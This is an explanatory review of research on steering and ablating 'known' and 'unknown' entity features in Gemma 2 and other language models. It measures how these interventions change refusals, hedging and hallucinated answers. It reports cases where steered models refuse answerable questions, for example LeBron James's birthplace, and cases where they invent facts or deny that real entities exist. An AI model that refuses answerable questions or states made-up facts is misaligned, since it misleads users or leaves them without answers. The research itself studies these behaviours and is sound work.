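# Steering "known" and "unknown" features in language models: effects on refusing, hedging and made-up answers

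## What the experiments change and what they measure

A language model that lacks an answer can decline to give one or produce a fluent but false one. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside these models that are correlated with recognising a name, and others that are correlated with being likely to have an answer. By strengthening or removing these patterns, they can make a model decline questions it would have answered and answer some it would have declined. It is much less clear what these interventions change in the model.

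In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) invented a player named Wilson Brown to see how a model handles a name it cannot know. Asked "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", the model might reply that it has no information about him. Ferrando and colleagues call this a *knowledge refusal*, to distinguish it from declining a harmful request. The model might instead guess a year in the early 1990s and add that it is unsure, which is *hedging*. Or it might state a full date, such as 14 March 1988, as fact. This is a *hallucination*, a false or unsupported statement that a model gives as an answer. The hedged guess has no more support than the exact date, but its wording warns the reader that it may be wrong. *Abstention* covers any way of not answering.

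Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, tests this with 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search engine or other tools, and is told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

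In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Knowing more does not seem to reduce guessing. From Argon to Carbon, the share of correct answers rose ten points to 58%, and the rate of guessing also rose. These scores measure what a model does when it lacks an answer, but researchers have to intervene inside the model to find out why it does so.

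### Directions, features and steering

A language model processes text as a sequence of word pieces and keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for each position. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The running total is the *residual stream*, and its value at a given layer and position is an activation. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to *directions*, which are fixed vectors whose strength in the activation rises and falls with the property. This is a working hypothesis, but much successful research relies on it.

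Nobody knows the useful directions in advance. One tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation **x** as a sum:

**x** ≈ a₁**d**₁ + a₂**d**₂ + a₃**d**₃ + … + **b**

Each **d** is a fixed direction, the number in front of it measures how active that direction is at the moment, and **b** is a constant vector. Training penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the count of non-zero numbers. The penalty on the count makes the SAE describe each activation with a few directions out of many thousands, and researchers hope that each of these will match something a person can name. A direction together with its activation is a *feature* (some papers say "latent"). People name features after training by looking at the texts on which they are active, so a label such as "unknown name" is an interpretation. Ferrando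 and colleagues found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that are active almost exclusively on names the model can recall facts about, and others that are active on names it cannot recall facts about.

*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

**x**_new = **x** + α**d**

The researcher chooses the number α. Its magnitude sets the size of the push, and its sign determines whether the push strengthens or weakens the property. If an SAE feature has activation 3, it contributes 3**d** to the sum, so raising the activation to 8 amounts to adding 5**d**.

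*Ablation* removes a direction, for example by projection, which subtracts from **x** the part that lies along **d**. For a two-dimensional example of both operations, let **x** = (2, 1) and **d** = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The strength of **d** in **x** is their dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

- Steering with α = 5 gives (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). The strength of **d** is now 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, up by exactly α.
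- Projecting **d** out gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The strength of **d** is now 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

Steering and ablation along **d** don't change the strength along any direction at right angles to **d**. Along (0.8, −0.6), for instance, the strength is 1 before and after either intervention. But directions in a real model often overlap. Suppose the first coordinate, the direction (1, 0), tracks some other property. Steering along **d** raises that property from 2 to 5, and ablation lowers it to 0.8, though neither was meant to affect it. So when steering along a "known name" direction changes a model's behaviour, the cause may be a property other than the one in the label.

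Ablation can also be permanent. Ferrando and colleagues edit every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, subtracting from each row its component along **d**:

W_new = W − W**d**ᵀ**d**

Here **d** is a row vector of length 1. By the same arithmetic as before, a row equal to (2, 1) would become (0.8, −0.6), and after the edit no layer can write along **d**. Switching off a single SAE feature is milder because it subtracts only that feature's contribution and does nothing where the feature is inactive. Projection also removes what other, overlapping features contribute along **d**.

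Steering with a large α can push an activation well beyond its normal range, and the result shows how the model behaves when the direction is very strong. Ablation is the better test of whether the model relies on the direction in ordinary use. A direction may affect the model's behavior under steering but not under ablation, or the reverse.

### Familiarity, an estimate of knowledge, and willingness to answer

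If steering along some direction makes a model decline a question it used to answer, the steering could have changed at least three things inside the model.

Steering could have changed *familiarity*, which is whether the model recognizes a name, regardless of whether it has learned the fact in question. Any large model recognizes the name LeBron James but not Wilson Brown. With familiarity turned down, the model should respond to a question about James as it does to one about Brown, and its responses to questions without names should change little.

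The push could instead have moved an *estimate of whether the model knows the answer*. This estimate is about a question rather than a name, so it can differ between two questions about the same person. A model probably knows when LeBron James was born but probably doesn't know who taught him in third grade. The estimate can also be high when the name is unfamiliar. A model can answer which sport the basketball player Wilson Brown plays without knowing anything about him, because the question contains the answer.

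Alternatively, the model's assessment of its own knowledge may be unchanged, and only its *willingness to answer* may have dropped. The instruction in AA-Omniscience to answer only when confident appears to act on willingness, since it neither adds nor removes facts. If willingness dropped far enough, a model would decline even to name the capital of France.

In ordinary text, familiarity with a name, the model's estimate of whether it can recall the facts, and its decision to answer tend to move together. Famous people appear often in training data, and models recall more facts about them and answer questions about them more readily. A researcher who looks for a direction by contrasting famous names with obscure ones will therefore find one that correlates with all three. The three may also form a chain, in which familiarity affects the estimate and the estimate affects the decision, so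 steering familiarity would change the other two as well. Ferrando and colleagues describe their directions as potentially encoding a form of self-knowledge, and add that it may be specific to the way models recall facts.

### Why a fall in hallucinations does not settle the matter

In a hypothetical example, a model is asked 100 questions, all of which have true answers. It answers 80 of them, 45 correctly and 35 wrongly, and declines 20. Researchers then try two interventions, one blunt and one selective. Each turns 30 of the 80 answers into refusals and leaves the other 50 unchanged. The remaining answers are 28 right and 22 wrong after the blunt intervention, compared with 43 right and 7 wrong after the selective one.

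| | No intervention | Blunt | Selective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 45 | 28 | 43 |
| Wrong answers | 35 | 22 | 7 |
| Refusals | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Coverage | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy among answers | 56% | 56% | 86% |
| Hallucination rate as in AA-Omniscience | 64% | 31% | 12% |
| Right minus wrong answers | 10 | 6 | 36 |

*Coverage* is the share of questions that the model answers. Here, either intervention lowers it from 80 out of 100 to 50 out of 100. *Accuracy among answers* is the share of those answers that are correct. It is 45 out of 80 before either intervention, 28 out of 50 after one and 43 out of 50 after the other.

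Both interventions reduced the number of errors. The blunt intervention removed 13 wrong answers and 17 right ones, as one would expect if it had withheld 30 answers at random, so the remaining answers are just as likely to be right as before. The selective intervention removed 28 wrong answers and only 2 right ones.

The hallucination rate can hide this. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, so each right answer that turns into a refusal lowers it. Under the blunt intervention, the rate halves, from 35 out of 55 to 22 out of 72. Jackson and colleagues also propose a net score, right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, which does reflect the damage, falling from 10 to 6. They acknowledge that this score has a weakness too. A model that declined every question would score 0, which in 2025 would have placed it fourth of the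 36 models they tested.

The choice of questions matters at least as much as the choice of score. If a test contains only invented names, an intervention that makes the model refuse every question would get a perfect score. Needless refusals show up only on questions the model could have answered. Researchers also need a rule for scoring hedged replies. Jackson and colleagues count a question as not attempted only when the model gives no answer, so an unsure guess at Wilson Brown's birth year would count as a wrong attempt. A researcher who searches replies for common refusal phrases might classify the same reply differently.

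Coverage and accuracy among answers are also a fairer way to compare whole models. For the October 2026 version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced, with the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy shows that about 22 in 100 replies were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right with a net score of 54, so only about 4 in 100 were wrong. Not counting partly correct answers, Fable 5.1 answered roughly 90% of the questions and was right on about three-quarters of those, while Carbon answered a little over 60% and was right on about 93% of those. Fable 5.1 gave ten more right answers per 100 questions but also about eighteen more wrong ones, so which model is preferable depends on how much harm an error does to the user.

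In the steering experiments, accuracy among answers distinguishes blunt refusal from selective refusal, but it only partly identifies what the steering acted on. Suppose a model answers whenever its estimate p of being right exceeds some threshold t. Lowering every estimate by 0.2 produces the same refusals as raising the threshold by 0.2, because p − 0.2 > t is the same condition as p > t + 0.2. If the model's estimates are good, it will decline the right questions in both cases, even though raising the threshold changes only its willingness to answer. Steering that changes how familiar a name seems to the model could also look selective if the test pairs famous names with facts the model knows and obscure names with facts it does not. A blunt result does not rule out an effect on the estimate, since the estimate may have been poor to begin with, or the steering may have been strong enough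 to outweigh every difference between questions.

Asking about obscure facts about famous people can help separate familiarity from the estimate. Separating the estimate from willingness requires another measure of the estimate, such as the probability the model gives, while it is being steered, that its own answer is right. That probability should fall if steering has lowered the estimate, but stay roughly the same if steering has only raised the threshold for answering.

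## Gemma 2: features for known and unknown names, and their effect on refusals

Research on steering these features began with Gemma 2, a family of small models whose weights Google has published. Ferrando, Obeso, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan posted their study in November 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They looked for directions that control knowledge refusals. Andy Arditi, Obeso, Nanda and others had already found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests.

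They first searched the base model, which Google had trained only to continue text, for features that distinguish names it can recall facts about from names it can't. Then they steered the chat model, which is the base model trained further to answer questions and follow instructions, and counted its refusals.

### Sorting names by what the model recalls

The names came from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and works.

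| Type | Names | Facts tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, running time, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year, genre |

Ferrando and colleagues gave the model sentences that stop just before a fact, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and compared its continuations with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded names with one right answer. They used half of the remaining names to find features, a tenth to choose settings such as the steering strength, and the rest to test the results.

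The labels therefore depend on the model. A song labelled unknown for Gemma 2 2B may be labelled known for the larger Gemma 2 9B.

The known and unknown labels are also noisy, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A model can guess facts about a name it has never seen, or know a lot about a name but miss the facts on the list. Lucky guesses are more likely to mislabel films, which have six facts each, than players, who have three. Suppose a model knows nothing about a film and has a 10% chance of guessing each fact. Its chance of getting at least two right, which would make the film count as known, is 1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 11%. For a player, the chance is about 3%.

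Random errors like these mix the two groups, which makes features look less accurate than they are. Systematic errors are more worrying. For example, the spelling of a city's name often hints at its country, so some cities may be labelled "known" only because the model guessed the country from the name.

### Choosing one feature for each group

A name usually spans several word pieces, and the model's early layers combine them at the last piece. Ferrando and colleagues recorded the residual stream there, layer by layer, and ran it through Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. In these SAEs a feature's activation is exactly zero unless it exceeds a threshold, so it is easy to count the names on which a feature is active. The separation score compares two such counts:

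s_known = (share of known names on which the feature is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

If a feature is active on 180 of 200 known names and 20 of 200 unknown names, s_known is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The score for detecting unknown names, s_unknown, is the negative of s_known, here −0.80.

A feature could score well on players just by responding to famous athletes. To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues calculated the score separately for each of the four types, noted each feature's lowest score, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. Here is how that works for three invented features:

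| Feature | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Feature A has the best average but is nearly useless for cities, and C works only for players, so the rule selects B. Features active on more than 2% of word pieces in random text were excluded beforehand, since they would not be specific to names.

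The separation score doesn't measure how strongly a feature responds. It also doesn't distinguish between missing unknown names and wrongly responding to known ones. A feature that is active on half of the unknown names and no known ones scores 0.5, as does a feature that is active on every unknown name and half of the known ones.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rise through the early layers, peak near layer 9 and then level off. The lowest score across the four types also rises towards the middle layers, so the most general features are there. The selected features come from the plateau after the peak. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) lists the known-entity feature at layer 13 and the unknown-entity feature at layer 15. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that a repeat with transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate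 what a layer computes, found entity features most densely at layer 10.

### How well the features track recall

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the two features with pairs of similar names. The known-entity feature is active on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Since the names in each pair share words, the features can't simply be responding to words like "Michael" or "Submarine". The researchers also tested the features on 40 machine-written sentences about companies, landmarks, scientific theories and invented fantasy names, and concluded that the features generalize well beyond the original four types.

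You can't estimate error rates well from hand-picked examples, so the researchers ran a more systematic check with 283 songs released after August 2024, too late for the models to have learned about them. The models included Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for which the researchers had repeated the search with a different set of SAEs.

| Share of new songs with | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
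| Known-entity feature active | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity feature active | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity features of both Gemma models missed nearly half of the new songs. Some of those misses may not be errors, because a new song can share its title with an older one or with an everyday phrase.

Che and Li measured each feature's AUROC on 800 names from Ferrando and colleagues' test set. AUROC is the chance that a feature ranks a randomly chosen known name and a randomly chosen unknown one in the correct order, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The known-entity feature scored 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745, although steering with the unknown-entity feature has by far the larger effect on refusals.

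Ferrando and colleagues concluded that the predictability of the text alone can't explain the features. Predictability could matter because the last piece of a famous title is easier to predict from the pieces before it than the last piece of an obscure one. But on ordinary web text, the correlations between the features' activations and the probability the model had given to each word piece were between 0.00 and 0.07 in all three models.

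This evidence is weaker than it looks for the known-entity feature. The feature is active on only 0.6% of word pieces, so it can't correlate strongly with a property that varies across all text. If the feature were simply on or off, the correlation would equal √(0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 0.077 times the gap in average probability between pieces with and without the feature, measured in standard deviations. The correlation in Gemma 2 2B was 0.067, which would imply a large gap of almost 0.9 standard deviations. However, a familiarity signal should also show a sizable gap, since a model that recognizes a name can also predict how it ends. The evidence is stronger for the unknown-entity feature in the same model, where the correlation was zero.

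### Adding the features to the chat model

For the main test, Ferrando and colleagues turned the unfinished sentences into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They steered at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of typical refusal phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information.

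Without steering, the model refused some questions of every type and answered the rest. Most of those answers were presumably wrong, since the base model had recalled nothing about these names. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four types, while adding the known-entity feature lowered them slightly.

Individual replies show both effects. The unsteered model correctly said that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but with the unknown-entity feature added, it replied that it couldn't provide real-time information such as birthplaces. The unsteered model declined to say when Wilson Brown, a made-up person, was born. Ferrando and colleagues show that with the known-entity feature added, it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

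Ferrando and colleagues plot their refusal rates as bars without printed values, but Che and Li report exact rates. In 2026, they repeated the steering with the same unknown-entity feature on 400 questions about unknown names, at the lower end of the original range of strengths. They used an OpenAI model to sort the replies by meaning, without indicating which came from the steered model. On a separate set of 574 replies that two people had labeled, it identified abstentions with a balanced accuracy of 94% (the average of its accuracy on abstentions and on other replies).

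| Questions about unknown names | Abstention without steering | Abstention with steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players (100) | 33% | 80% |
| Films (100) | 30% | 82% |
| Cities (100) | 35% | 78% |
| Songs (100) | 34% | 76% |
| All 400, sorted by meaning | 33% | 79% |
| All 400, by refusal phrases | 33% | 92% |

The effect is large and similar for all four types. The last row uses the original phrase-matching rule, and its 92% is close to what Ferrando and colleagues found. Sorting replies by meaning gives a figure 13 points lower. Without steering, the two rules give nearly the same count, 130 and 132 abstentions. With steering, phrase matching gives 369 and sorting by meaning gives 316. The OpenAI model had instructions to treat any reply with a substantive answer as an answer, even if it also contained refusal language. The counts probably differ because strong steering sometimes makes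 Gemma write a refusal phrase and answer anyway.

Steering barely changed the mix of reasons the model gave for not answering. About a third of the abstentions rejected the question's premise, for example by stating that the person or film doesn't exist, both before steering (43 of 132) and after (105 of 316). These questions were about real entries in Wikidata, so a reply that denies a film's existence is false, even though it counts as an abstention. An intervention that makes a model abstain more often can therefore also make it produce more of these false statements.

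Because all the questions were about unknown names, neither experiment measures how many good answers the model would lose under steering. The reply about LeBron James suggests that it would lose many at this strength. The experiments still test whether the direction can cause refusals, but the near-100% figure is not evidence that steering makes the model better at choosing when to refuse.

### A push far outside the normal range

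Ferrando and colleagues chose steering strengths α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector in the relevant layers. If the original vector has length 1 and the added one has length 2 and lies roughly at right angles to it, their sum has length √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24. Each layer of Gemma 2 rescales the vector to a standard length before using it, so everything the original vector carried shrinks to 1/2.24, or 45%, of its usual strength. Steering therefore weakens the model's other information about the question while strengthening the feature.

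The paper's appendix shows how the chat model's reply changes as the steering strength increases, when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. Barnhorst is unknown to Gemma 2 2B.

| α | Content of the reply |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Born in Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Born in Germany |
| 200 and 300 | No access to real-time information |
| 400 | No information found about a player of this name |
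| 500 | The question seems to be about Barnhorst, a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Unable to give details of his birthplace |
| 700 | A request for the correct spelling of the name |
| 800 to 1,000 | The question seems to be about "Leo Barnhart", a professional soccer player |
| 1,100 | An instruction to associate "Leo Barnhart" with baseball |
| 1,200 | An apology for having no access to real-time information |

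At a steering strength of 100, the answer becomes vaguer, and at 200, roughly the length of the residual stream, it becomes a refusal. The replies don't follow a steady trend after that. At 500, which is within the range used for the main test, the model neither refuses nor gives a birthplace, and it gets his sport wrong, since the players in this dataset played basketball. At 700 and above, most replies start with stray characters. This is only one question, but it shows that strong steering can produce garbled or irrelevant text as well as refusals.

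Che and Li compared the effect of steering on the feature with the feature's values without steering. An SAE uses one vector to read a feature's activation and another to write the feature back. For the unknown-entity feature, the dot product of the two is about 0.28, so adding 400**d** raises the reading by about 113. On 400 questions about unknown names, the unsteered readings had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. Steering raised the median to about 118, nearly four times that maximum.

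They then set the feature to a chosen value at the last piece of the name and left all other positions alone. Without this change, the model abstained on 37.0% of the questions. With the feature at 15.5, near the top of its normal range, the model abstained on 38.5%. The 95% interval for this 1.5-point increase is −1.2 to 4.2, so there may be no effect. With the feature at 117.8, the value that the original steering reaches, the model abstained on 49.0%.

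All the names in this test were unknown to start with, so the feature may already have been high enough on many of them to have whatever effect it normally has. Increasing it further would then do little. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary differences in this feature determine which unknown names the model declines to discuss.

The test also shows that the effect depends heavily on which tokens are steered. At the same extreme value, steering only the name's last token added 12 points, while the original procedure, which also steers the tokens after the name, added 46. The two figures come from different samples of the same pool of questions, but the gap is far too large for sampling to explain. Most of the original effect apparently requires steering at the end of the user's message, just before the model starts its reply. Steering there could change how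 the model opens its reply without changing how familiar the name seems.

### Removing the unknown-entity direction

Ablation avoids the problem of steering too strongly. When Ferrando and colleagues projected the unknown-entity direction out of the chat model's weights, the model refused far fewer questions about unknown names. The edit added no new facts to the model, so most of the answers that replaced refusals were presumably made up.

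This is better evidence than the steering that the chat model's refusals depend on something along this direction. It is less certain what that something is, because the edit applies to all layers and positions and would also weaken any separate signal for declining to answer that lies partly along **d**.

The effect of an ablation can depend heavily on how many layers and tokens it covers. Che and Li tested a different direction in the same chat model, which controls whether the model refuses when a prompt instructs it to. Setting that direction to zero in one layer and at one token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while removing it from all layers and tokens lowered them by 45. A large effect from editing every matrix therefore doesn't show that the signal at the name's last token, where Ferrando and colleagues found their feature, was responsible.

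A model that receives badly disrupted input might well decline to answer or ask for clarification, as Gemma did when it asked how to spell Barnhorst's name. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with 10 randomly chosen SAE features at the same layer and strength. They plotted the mean and standard deviation of the resulting refusal rates next to their main results, but didn't discuss how the random features did. Ten is a small sample from an SAE with many thousands of features, some of which may affect refusals for reasons unrelated to names. They report no such control for the weight edit, so we can't tell from their results how many refusals the model would lose if they removed some other direction.

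### Refusals are easier to cause than to prevent

Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals almost to the maximum, whereas adding the known-entity feature lowered them only slightly. This is partly because refusals had more room to rise than to fall. In Che and Li's replication, the unsteered model abstained on about a third of the questions, so its abstention rate could rise by about 67 points but fall by only about 33. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the weight edit lowered refusals by a large amount on the same kind of questions.

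The chat model may refuse when it detects an unfamiliar name, not merely when signs of familiarity are missing. Adding the known-entity direction does not directly remove the unknown-entity signal, so that signal could still trigger a refusal. Removing the unknown-entity direction would prevent this. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the known-entity feature detected familiar names well and had little influence on the reply.

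Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B already refused most questions about unknown names, which left little room for an increase, so they also tested it on known names. Adding its unknown-entity feature raised refusals, and removing that feature's direction from the weights lowered them. Adding the known-entity feature did not lower refusals.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a later study of Polish models, reports that steering can suppress abstention as easily as it can induce it. The lopsided effect may therefore be specific to the features or models that Ferrando and colleagues used, rather than true of familiarity signals in general.

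In Qwen3.6-27B, a model trained for reasoning and more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B, even the effect on refusing is in doubt. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a feature at layer 31 that separates known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, better than Gemma's unknown-entity feature. Steering with that one feature did not make the model's refusals match what it knew any better. So this larger model also has a recognition feature, but there is no sign yet that steering a single such feature gives useful control over its refusals.

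### From the base model to the chat model

Google trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on the base model, and Ferrando and colleagues found their features in that model too, but steering with these features changed refusals in the chat model. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 mentions fine-tuning data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. The base model had no such training.

One half of the explanation is that the two models are similar inside. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a direction that tracks some property in the base model will often still track it afterwards. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports a direct test of this in two other models, Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The test replaced a chat model's middle-layer activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them and measured how well the model still predicted text. An SAE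 trained on the base model did about as well as one trained on the chat model. However, base-model SAEs failed on the fewer than 1% of activations that are unusually large, and they did not transfer in the first-generation Gemma 2B, so transfer in Gemma 2 was not guaranteed.

Similar activations explain why the direction still exists in the chat model, but not why it affects refusals. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning used an existing mechanism. To learn when to decline, a model needs an internal sign that it lacks an answer. The base model has a feature that correlates with failing to recall facts, and connecting this feature to refusals probably takes smaller changes to the weights than building a new detector.

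Models come to refuse harmful requests in a similar way. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models already refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models 90%, while both refused only 3% of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the same direction controlled these refusals before and after chat training, which strengthened it.

The parallel also suggests another way knowledge refusals could have arisen. The base model may have already learned from ordinary web text that statements such as "little is known about him" tend to follow obscure names, and chat training may have only strengthened this link. Steering the base model with the unknown-entity feature would help distinguish the two accounts. If the model began to write that no information was available, at least part of the link would have to predate chat training.

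Neither account explains what happens in the several layers between the name and the reply. Ferrando and colleagues traced some of this, and found that steering with the same features changes how much later layers attend to the name and shifts the model's answer to a yes-or-no question about whether it knows the name.

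## What the Gemma 2 features change inside the model

In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature is at layer 15, and ten more layers follow before the model outputs a word. These layers retrieve the requested fact and determine whether the model answers or refuses. Steering could disturb either process. Ferrando and colleagues mainly studied the retrieval.

### How a model recalls a fact

To continue the sentence "LeBron James joined the", a model has to bring information from the name to the word "the", where it computes the next word. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head computes a query vector **q** at the current position, and a key **k**ⱼ and a value **v**ⱼ at every position j up to that point. Leaving out scaling constants, position j receives this share of the head's attention:

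wⱼ = exp(**q** · **k**ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(**q** · **k**ᵢ)

The head then adds the values, weighted by these shares, to the current position. Suppose the match **q** · **k** is 2 for the name and 0 for five other positions. The name gets e² / (e² + 5) ≈ 60% of the attention. If the match falls to 1, the name's share drops to 35%, and the head adds less of the name's value.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen positions and watched when predictions suffered. They describe recall in three steps:

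1. Early layers enrich the vector at the name's last token with many attributes of the person or thing.
2. Information about what the sentence asks for, such as a team, travels to the final position.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the final position query the enriched name and extract the matching attribute.

The heads do more than transport facts, because they often store links between names and attributes in their own weights.

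The heads that extract attributes are also imprecise. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied sentences of the form "X plays the sport of" and found that some heads attend mostly to the name and extract attributes of the person even when the sentence calls for something else. Other heads attend to the words "plays the sport of" and promote many sports at once, and a third group does both. The right answer becomes the most likely because both the name and the wording promote it. This suggests how a model can guess fluently about an unfamiliar name, since the wording alone still promotes a list of plausible answers.

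Ferrando and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Two heads in the 2B model matter for all four types of name: L18H5, which is head 5 in layer 18, and L20H3. These are some of the words that each promotes most strongly:

| Name | L18H5 | L20H3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kawhi Leonard (player) | Clippers, Niagara, Raptors | NBA, basketball, Clippers |
| Detmold (city) | Westfalen, Lancaster, Volkswagen | Germans, German, Germany |
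| "Boombastic" (song) | Jamaican, Reggae, Caribbean | reggae, Jamaican, music |

Leonard did play for the Clippers and the Raptors, but "Lancaster" is no help with Detmold.

The details of recall vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, attention in the early layers contributes more to recall at the name's last token than the MLP, the other main component of each layer. Results on Gemma's recall may therefore not carry over to Qwen.

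### Activation patching

Ferrando and colleagues traced this path with *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In their example, the model predicts "Lakers" after "LeBron James joined the" and "Warriors" after "Wilson Brown joined the". They replace the residual stream at "Brown" in one layer with the residual stream at "James" from the same layer, then let the run continue. If the model now favours "Lakers", the copied vector held enough information to produce that answer.

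A model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The measure of success is a ratio:

recovered = (Lakers logit − Warriors logit, after patching) / (Lakers logit − Warriors logit, in the James run)

As an invented example, suppose the difference is 4 in the James run and −2 in the Brown run. If patching raises the Brown run's difference to 3, the ratio is 3/4 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 means complete recovery. Repeating the procedure for each layer and position shows where the information is at each layer. Copying the output of a single head at the final position shows which heads move it there.

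Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying activations from the intact run into the altered one identifies those that are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way identifies those that are necessary for it. Ferrando and colleagues copied from prompts with known names into prompts with unknown ones, so they tested sufficiency.

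Results can also depend on how researchers alter the prompt and what they measure. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend replacing words with comparable words, partly because some other ways of corrupting a prompt may push the model into abnormal states. Swapping one name for another follows that advice, but a known and an unknown name differ in both familiarity and the facts attached to them, and the copied vector carries both kinds of information.

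### Attention to known and unknown names

Attention heads L18H5 and L20H3 attend more strongly to the name's last token when the name is known. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues had already linked attention to a name with accurate answers about it. Ferrando and colleagues steered with the entity features at the name's last token to test whether those features cause the difference in attention.

Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name, even when the name was known, while adding the known-entity feature increased it. The effects were strongest in the heads that extract attributes. Steering probably affects attention by changing the vector at the name, which makes the key computed from that vector match the query better or worse.

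For comparison, Ferrando and colleagues also steered with a random vector of the same length and with random SAE features. They show most of these results as plots but also report significance tests on 100 prompts, comparing each entity feature with 10 random features at the same layer and strength. The tests compare average changes across all the heads in later layers. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the entity feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

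| Feature added | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known-entity (raises attention) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unknown-entity (lowers attention) | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the 9B model's unknown-entity feature, which reduced attention hardly more than a random feature would. The second-best unknown-entity feature in that model did better, at 9 of 10. These counts measure how reliable each effect is, not how large.

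The steering was fairly moderate. For the Gemma models α was 100, which is at most a quarter of the strength that Ferrando and colleagues used to cause refusals, and about half the length of the residual stream in the 2B model. By the same arithmetic as before, the model's other information keeps about 89% of its usual strength, compared with 45% in the refusal experiments. The objection that the steering overwhelmed this information is therefore weaker for the attention results.

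Attention scores don't measure how much of a fact a head picks up from the name. Steering at the name changes the value vectors as well as the keys, so a head might attend to the name as much as before but pick up different information.

### An "unknown" signal or missing facts

The steered chat model's refusal to say where LeBron James was born has two possible explanations. Later layers may use the unknown-entity direction as a signal that the name is unknown, and start a refusal even though the answer is available. Or the steering may stop "Akron" from reaching the position where the reply begins, and the model may refuse because the answer is missing there.

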